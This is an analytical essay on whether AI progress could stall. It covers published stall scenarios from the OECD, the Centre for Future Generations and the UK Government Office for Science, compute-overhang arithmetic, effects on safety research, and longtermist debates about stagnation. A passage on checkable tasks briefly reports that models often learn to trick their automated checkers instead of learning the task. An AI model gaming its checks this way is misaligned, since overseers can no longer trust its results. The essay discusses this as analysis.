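Mohamed Mabrok's *The Non-Optimality of Scientific Knowledge* warns that AI could strengthen lock-in, but also gives reasons why AI might weaken it. A model's training text includes abandoned theories and unexplained failures, so the model may connect a forgotten idea with a current problem. AI systems also have no careers to protect and have not spent years mastering one approach. But Mabrok observes that the great majority of AI work in science today speeds up existing approaches instead of questioning them.

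An AI agent's lack of a career may matter less than he suggests, because developers decide what it is rewarded for. An agent rewarded for quick, measurable gains would abandon a method that shows results only at large scale, just as a person with a small computer would. Developers could also tell a thousand agents to each try a different neglected method, which no university could ask of its staff. Whether AI widens the search will probably depend on how much computing power companies are willing to devote to experiments that are likely to fail.

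So far, AI does not seem to have made research narrow faster. Bekkerman and colleagues found that the diversity of computer science research did not decline faster after 2022. But their data ends in 2025, before Claude led more than a tiny share of Anthropic's research.

### A delay or a freeze

Neural networks were once the neglected alternative. Fishman and Hancox-Li recount how Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved that the simplest networks could not compute certain quantities unless they had connections to every input. Networks with several layers could overcome this limit, but critics dismissed them as impossible to compute in practice. In the 1980s, researchers found they could train such networks efficiently with backpropagation, which traces an error back through the layers to work out how each weight should change.

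Deep learning lacked enough data and suitable hardware until the 2010s. Klinger and colleagues point out that companies had developed the hardware, GPUs, for video games. A few groups had kept working on neural networks through decades of little funding, and were ready when the hardware arrived. Klinger and colleagues quote the AI researcher Joshua Tenenbaum, who hopes his own work will follow the same course but thinks it could take another couple of decades.

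Neural networks took about 25 years to go from workable training to wide success, so lock-in can cause a very long stall. But the stall did end, and Hooker also describes the effect of hardware lotteries as a delay. The example is somewhat biased, because people remember neural networks for their eventual success. Other methods may have been just as good but never got hardware that suited them as well as GPUs suited neural networks. Arthur expected the history of technology to contain many such losers.

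Suppose that during a stall there is a 3% chance each year that someone makes a neglected method work. The average wait is about 33 years, but success is almost certain eventually, so this is a long delay rather than a freeze. A freeze requires the yearly chance to keep shrinking. If it began at 10% and halved every year, there would be an 81% chance that nobody ever succeeded.

The chance of switching to another method could shrink if the people who understand the alternatives retired without training successors, if chips became too specialised to run anything else, or if researchers stopped publishing. But old papers and datasets would remain, and computing power would probably keep getting cheaper. If computing per dollar grows 1.5-fold a year, the rate in *From AGI to ASI*, then in about 22 years the cost of one Kempner award at Harvard would buy as much computing power as was used to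 train Grok 4. A budget a tenth as large could do so less than six years later. A stall might slow this trend by discouraging investment in chips, but experiments of that size would stay out of public researchers' reach for good only if the trend stopped almost completely.

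## What a stall would mean for later systems

However long a stall lasted, people would have only the systems that existed when it began. Their abilities would depend on when progress stopped and whether it stopped everywhere. Three groups have published scenarios in which AI progress stops or slows before 2030, and enough time has passed to check some of their dates.

### Published scenarios of a stall

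*Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026), written for the OECD, describes four possible futures for AI. In one, "Progress Stalls", the best systems of 2030 closely resemble those of 2025. They are easier to use and built into more products, but they still invent facts, lose track of long tasks and can barely learn new skills. The team compares this to passenger aircraft, whose speed rose quickly from 1930 to 1960 and then levelled off at about 500 knots.

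The stall could happen because larger models or more training in reasoning stop bringing gains, because developers cannot get more computing power or data, or because investors leave. In this scenario, no invention as important as the Transformer arrives in time to prevent the plateau. The stall could therefore happen even if website owners keep their sites open.

Hobbs and colleagues made their scenarios concrete by estimating the length of the tasks that AI systems could finish more than half the time, measured by how long a human expert would need. In the "Progress Stalls" scenario, this length doubles once from its 2025 level and then stays there. In "Progress Slows", it keeps doubling, but each doubling takes 30% longer.

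| Type of task | 2030 in "Progress Stalls" | 2030 in "Progress Slows" |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific reasoning | 1 day | more than 1 month |
| Mathematics | 3 hours | 17 days |
| Software engineering | 4 hours | 2 days |
| Using a computer | 3 minutes | 3 hours |
| Finding things on websites | 4 minutes | 1 hour |
| Controlling a simulated robot arm | 3 minutes | 1 hour |

"Progress Stalls" has two variations. In "AI as a Narrow Tool", systems get better at problems such as coding and mathematics, but the gains do not spread to other work. In "Simple AI Agents", systems get better at monitoring their own work, so they can do simple computer tasks with little help. Hobbs and colleagues assign no probabilities, but they give good reasons to doubt a complete stall. They think that some useful algorithms will probably appear by 2030 and that larger models will probably bring at least small improvements.

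The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, comes closer to combining the premises about data and methods. In "Plateau", one of five scenarios in its *The future of AI*, companies hit a "data wall" after using all the high-quality text on the internet. Synthetic data proves costly and ineffective, and nobody works out how to learn much more from a fixed dataset. However, the companies run short because they have used up the text, not because its owners have closed off access. Public AI development also flourishes, as volunteers adapt open models in crowdsourced training runs.

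"Plateau" has two endings. In both, the leading company bets in 2027 on a new training approach and five times more computing power than any public model has used. In the first ending, this brings only modest gains, and an AI winter follows in which existing tools keep spreading. In the second, the bet succeeds, an open-weight developer matches the result four months later, and criminals use altered copies of the open model for a wave of cyberattacks.

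The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), written for British policymakers, includes a milder scenario called "Slow Burn". Progress slows after 2028 because of limited computing power, the limits of current designs, and a lack of good datasets for many kinds of specialised work. A fall in the AI market in 2028 temporarily slows economic growth. The scenario describes a slowdown rather than a stall, since the systems of 2030 are still substantially more capable than those of 2026.

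Parts of the first two scenarios are already out of date. Hobbs and colleagues, using evidence up to October 2025, assumed that AI systems in 2030 would complete four-hour software tasks with a 50% success rate. The Government Office for Science reports that METR, an organisation that tests AI models, had measured about 12 hours at the same success rate by February 2026. CFG expected progress to have largely levelled off by late 2026, but Epoch AI's index was still rising in September.

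CFG also expected an investment drought by then. Instead, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon planned to spend about $725 billion on capital projects in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware. That is nearly as much as the $736 billion forecast that Hobbs and colleagues cite for the five biggest-spending American companies over 2025 and 2026 combined. The main date in "Slow Burn" is still ahead, and the missed dates do not rule out a data wall. But a stall that began now would leave the world with much stronger systems than the OECD's scenario assumes.

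### If every capability stopped

Even if AI capabilities stopped advancing completely, developers could still improve the systems in many other ways. Airliners kept getting safer and cheaper to run after their speed levelled off. CFG expects something similar for AI, with developers compressing the best models until they run on phones and laptops. A 2035 model might therefore be no more capable than a 2028 model but cost far less to run.

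A later system's knowledge could still be current during a stall. A company with access to news archives and scientific journals could retrain the same design on fresh text every year, and the new model would cover recent events without reasoning any better. If the company also lost access to fresh text, its models would become outdated. If a tenth of what a programmer needs to know changed each year, less than half of a model's programming knowledge would still be current after seven years (0.9⁷ ≈ 48%). The model could look up the rest where publishers allowed it, but it would have to do so again for every task because it could not retain what it looked up.

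Speakers of smaller languages would start the stall at a disadvantage. Hobbs and colleagues cite research showing that models reason much worse in languages with little training text. CFG is optimistic and imagines local models flourishing once the most advanced models stop improving. That seems plausible for a language with a large press and many programmers. A language with few written records would gain less, because somebody would have to write and share the text needed to adapt a model to it. Specialised work would have a similar problem wherever the useful information is private or unwritten.

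If research stalled, more organisations could build the best models than can today. Open-weight models, which are only a few months behind the best closed ones, would quickly catch up. In "Slow Burn", the Government Office for Science expects competition to shift towards price, which would favour China because of its energy supply and manufacturing. It also expects control of high-quality data to become a major source of economic and political power. Companies with equally good methods would compete partly on data that their rivals lacked.

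### If only public science stopped

Suppose instead that university groups and open projects can no longer do useful AI research, while companies carry on in private. Customers might notice little. Companies would have fewer trained researchers to hire and would lose some ideas, since universities produced 7 of the 36 pre-training innovations on Barnett's list. But the companies' models would keep improving, and licensed data and user records would keep the models' knowledge fairly current.

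Outsiders would depend on whatever weights they had already downloaded, unless companies kept releasing new ones. If the best score on Epoch AI's index kept rising by 14 points a year for five years while public models did not improve, the gap would grow by 70 points. GPT-4 and GPT-6 Astra are about 41 points apart, so a researcher using public models in 2031 would be studying something more outdated than GPT-4 was in 2026.

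Companies would choose which languages and subjects AI systems get better at. Unless a government pays, they have much less reason to serve a language with 50,000 speakers than Hindi, which has hundreds of millions. Research without paying customers would also suffer. That could include work on diseases of poor countries and independent research on how AI systems fail, which companies may not want to fund.

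The three stall scenarios are all about the frontier, so none of them describes this case. The closest match is another CFG scenario, "Big AI", in which capabilities keep rising. By 2027, a crisis over deepfakes leads the United States to restrict open models, investors demand closed systems, and a few firms come to dominate. In one ending, those firms control AI so completely that even governments cannot challenge them. The cause in this scenario is fear of misuse rather than a collapse of shared resources, but the public would lose much of the same access.

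Hobbs and colleagues say that the concentration of money, computing power and talent could either speed up or slow down AI progress. If companies searched too narrowly, and outsiders could no longer test the methods those companies ignored, a stall in open research might eventually spread to the frontier.

### If only checkable tasks kept improving

Progress could continue in mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answers, after it had stopped elsewhere. Much of "Slow Burn" fits this pattern. In it, AI systems write nearly all code by 2030 and outperform experts in software engineering and cybersecurity, but skilled people are still better at setting goals, negotiating and making value judgements.

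In June 2026, Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who expects language models to have lasting weaknesses, compared them to chess engines. Each new version of the engine Stockfish easily beats the last but is no better at sports trivia. On a test that was half chess puzzles and half sports trivia, even a perfect chess engine would score only 50%. An average score across many tasks could therefore level off while a model was still getting much better at some of them.

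The knowledge of such models would go out of date unevenly. A model could learn a new programming library by writing code with it, reading the error messages and trying again, but no experiment in a sandbox would reveal who had won an election or how a court had interpreted a new law. Progress in mathematics would help every country but do little to improve a model's Welsh or Yoruba, because no program can reliably judge whether a paragraph sounds natural.

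Companies would build the best of these models because they could afford far more attempts at each problem than public groups could. Good checkers might be the scarcest input. "Plateau" says that every field needs its own checker, and that models often learn to trick it instead of learning the task. Checkers written by AI systems are cheaper but easier to trick.

This case might not last, because programs can check some research on learning methods. Benchmarks such as Slowrun already measure a model's loss, which is its error in predicting text it has never seen. Systems that excelled at programming could try thousands of variations and keep those that lowered the loss. If they found a method that needed much less data, progress could resume in the subjects where it had stopped. They would be less likely to find a method whose advantage appeared only at large scale, or one that improved skills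 the loss hardly reflects.

### Computing power waiting for a better method

A stall could end more abruptly than it began. According to the overhang argument, if computing power keeps growing while methods stop improving, researchers will have far more of it to use on the next good method as soon as they find one.

Suppose the computing power available for the largest training run grows 2.5-fold a year during a five-year stall. By the end, it is 2.5⁵ ≈ 98 times what it was at the start. A company that discovered a better method in the fifth year could soon use it at that scale. If it had found the method at the start, it would have needed five years to reach that scale, and other people would have seen weaker versions along the way. The company could also run many more copies of the finished system if its computing power for running systems had grown too.

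The Government Office for Science makes a similar point without calculations, warning that slow progress could leave institutions more "surprised" by a later breakthrough, perhaps from a design that depends less on scale. Although institutions might have had longer to prepare, they might also have stopped expecting a breakthrough.

The overhang would be especially useful for ensembles, which need less data but more computing power. By Baron and colleagues' rule of thumb, ensembles become worthwhile for a dataset the size of Llama 3's at about 300 times Grok 4's training compute. If training compute grew 2.5-fold a year, the largest runs would get from Grok 4's level to that point in a little over six years. A stall caused by a shortage of text could therefore end partly because enough computing power had become available to use a method that researchers already knew about.

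This assumes that companies keep buying processors for models that are not improving, but investors might refuse to fund those purchases. If computing power per dollar kept growing about 1.5-fold a year, the overhang would depend on spending as follows.

| Spending on the largest runs | Annual growth in computing power | Total growth after five years |
|---|---|---|
| Rises by two-thirds a year | 2.5-fold | 98-fold |
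| Stays the same | 1.5-fold | 7.6-fold |
| Falls by a third a year | none | none |

The published scenarios differ on what investors would do. In "Plateau", funding for huge data centres dries up, although companies finish those already under construction. In "Slow Burn", the market mostly recovers by 2030 and developers put more money into industrial supply chains and products. Hobbs and colleagues allow for high investment even during a stall. If demand for existing models grew, companies would have a reason to keep buying processors, many of which they could later use for training. An overhang is therefore most likely if AI has stopped improving but still sells well.

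A new method might also need years of tuning or run badly on existing chips, as Hooker's account of the hardware lottery suggests. The first company to use it would then have to scale it up more gradually, which would give outsiders more warning.

### More time for safety research, but fewer researchers

A long stall looks attractive for safety because researchers could study systems that did not keep changing. They could repeat tests, examine how a model produces its answers, and find out which safeguards fail in ordinary use. Governments would have time to write rules for systems they had seen. In the gentler ending of "Plateau", slow change gives most people time to adapt, and large organisations strengthen their defences against AI-assisted crime.

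But the researchers would need funding and access. In "Slow Burn", security measures contain most harms, yet cuts in investment have held back safety research. The loss would be greater if public science had stopped. A stall could then allow more time for independent research but result in less of it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 outside groups would have studied AI systems for three years before a new method arrived, completing 300 group-years of work. If a stall delayed the method until the tenth year but left only 20 groups able to do the research, they would complete only 200 group-years.

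Some of that work might also be about the wrong kind of system. In 2023, Byrnes argued that a plateau in language models would not remove the danger from AI, because the main reasons for thinking powerful AI could be dangerous are older than language models and do not depend on them. Researchers would still be looking for other methods, and he thought ten or twenty years could be enough to invent one, refine it and build it at scale.

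He also suspected that a better method would need no more computing power than GPT-4 did, and perhaps much less. If so, an overhang would already exist, and a stall in spending would not remove it. He would have been slightly less worried if he had believed that language models were enough to transform the world, because he expected their successors to rely much more on reinforcement learning, which he thinks generally makes AI harder to keep safe.

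An unfamiliar method could also be easier to control, as someone replied to Byrnes. Some work on language models would still be useful even if their successors were different. Secure computers, tests for dangerous knowledge and procedures for reporting accidents would help with almost any powerful system, but a technique for finding a particular concept inside a Transformer might be useless for one of LeCun's world models. How much a stall helped would depend on how much of the research would carry over to new systems.

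Byrnes would not want open science to continue unchanged either, and has asked researchers to keep ideas that could bring powerful AI closer out of public papers and code. His position conflicts with the case for a research commons, because publishing a method lets outsiders check it but also lets more people build on it. It should be possible to give safety researchers access to models without publishing every advance in training, but if the commons collapsed, companies would decide who got that access. A shortage that slowed the growth of models could also push researchers towards new algorithms. Byrnes thought this was the more likely effect of a deliberate pause in scaling, though he was not very confident.

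### Stagnation and the long-term future

Longtermists think improving the very long-term future is a key moral priority, and some regard stagnation as a disaster in itself. The philosopher Nick Bostrom counts "permanent stagnation" as one kind of existential catastrophe. Humanity would survive but never reach technological maturity, roughly the point at which it has the most powerful technologies possible.

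A long delay is not an existential catastrophe under Bostrom's definition, which requires the loss to be permanent. If civilisation would otherwise last a million years, a 50-year stall would take up 0.005% of that time. The delay could still be terrible for people alive at the time, for example if a cure came too late for them, but humanity would keep its long-term potential.

Even a permanent plateau might not deserve the same priority as extinction. The Effective Altruism Forum essay *existential risk is badly named* separates the two because most ethical views prioritize preventing extinction, while the case for preventing stagnation is less certain. Someone who cares mainly about how well people live could find a plateau above today's level disappointing but not catastrophic.

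In *What We Owe the Future*, the philosopher William MacAskill worries about stagnation for a different reason. He thinks it may be "one of the biggest sources of risk" of extinction or permanent collapse, according to Reason's *What We Owe the Future Is Liberalism*. Civilisation could get stuck when it can make terrible weapons but cannot yet defend against them, and the longer it stays there, the more likely a catastrophe becomes.

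According to a critical review, *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* (2022), William MacAskill expects stagnation because innovation keeps getting harder and people have fewer children as countries get richer. By one estimate, each doubling of technology takes four times as much research as the one before. If the first doubling took ten years and the number of researchers stayed the same, the next would take 40 years and the one after that 160. Advanced AI could prevent stagnation by doing much of the research, so a freeze in AI would remove one of the main ways to avoid it.

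MacAskill's argument applies only if the delay is long, though it need not be permanent. If the dangerous period carries a 0.1% chance of catastrophe each year, ten extra years add about 1%, a century 9.5% and a thousand years 63%. The ten-year delay would still lower the overall risk if it reduced the chance of a catastrophe caused by AI by more than about one percentage point. AI is both part of the danger and a possible way out of it. Works in Progress' *The Risks of Stagnation* describes the same tension, since the technical progress that drives economic growth also brings risks such as engineered pathogens and rogue AI.

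MacAskill doubts that inferior technologies last forever. In a 2022 interview with 80,000 Hours, he said he had found "approximately zero examples of plausible technological lock-in". He was thinking about millions of years, over which even a small annoyance with a keyboard would give people a reason to change it. His view allows for decades of lock-in of the kind Arthur described, but it counts against a permanent freeze in AI methods.

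A stronger claim is that humanity would stagnate forever without advanced AI. People who argue this think that settling other star systems, or protecting the Earth from every natural disaster, is practically impossible without AI. Humanity might live for another 100,000 years much as it does now, until an asteroid or a supervolcano killed everyone. The loss would be almost as great as if humanity had died out this century.

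This argument holds only if the freeze is permanent and AI stops at a level too low to help. Even a thousand-year delay would leave plenty of time for those projects. A stall that began in the late 2020s would leave people with systems that already did hours of skilled work and assisted scientists, and people would have no reason to stop using them. Human researchers with such tools might make slow progress for a very long time.

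People who expect humanity to muddle through reply that one technology can stop while the rest of society carries on. Nuclear power is their best example. No American reactor whose construction began after 1978 entered commercial service until 2023. Regulation and cost were enough to cause this, though someone who knew in 1978 that it would happen might have predicted a war or an economic collapse. Other industries kept growing. On this view, medicine and energy supply would keep gradually improving even if AI stalled.

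The comparison is imperfect because AI may be useful for research in almost every field, so its absence could slow other industries more than the lack of new reactors did. The precedents also last only about 50 years, so they are good evidence about a delay but almost none about a freeze. They do not contradict MacAskill as much as they seem to. With a 0.1% annual risk, a 50-year delay would add about 5 percentage points to the chance of catastrophe, so avoiding one would still be by far the most likely result.
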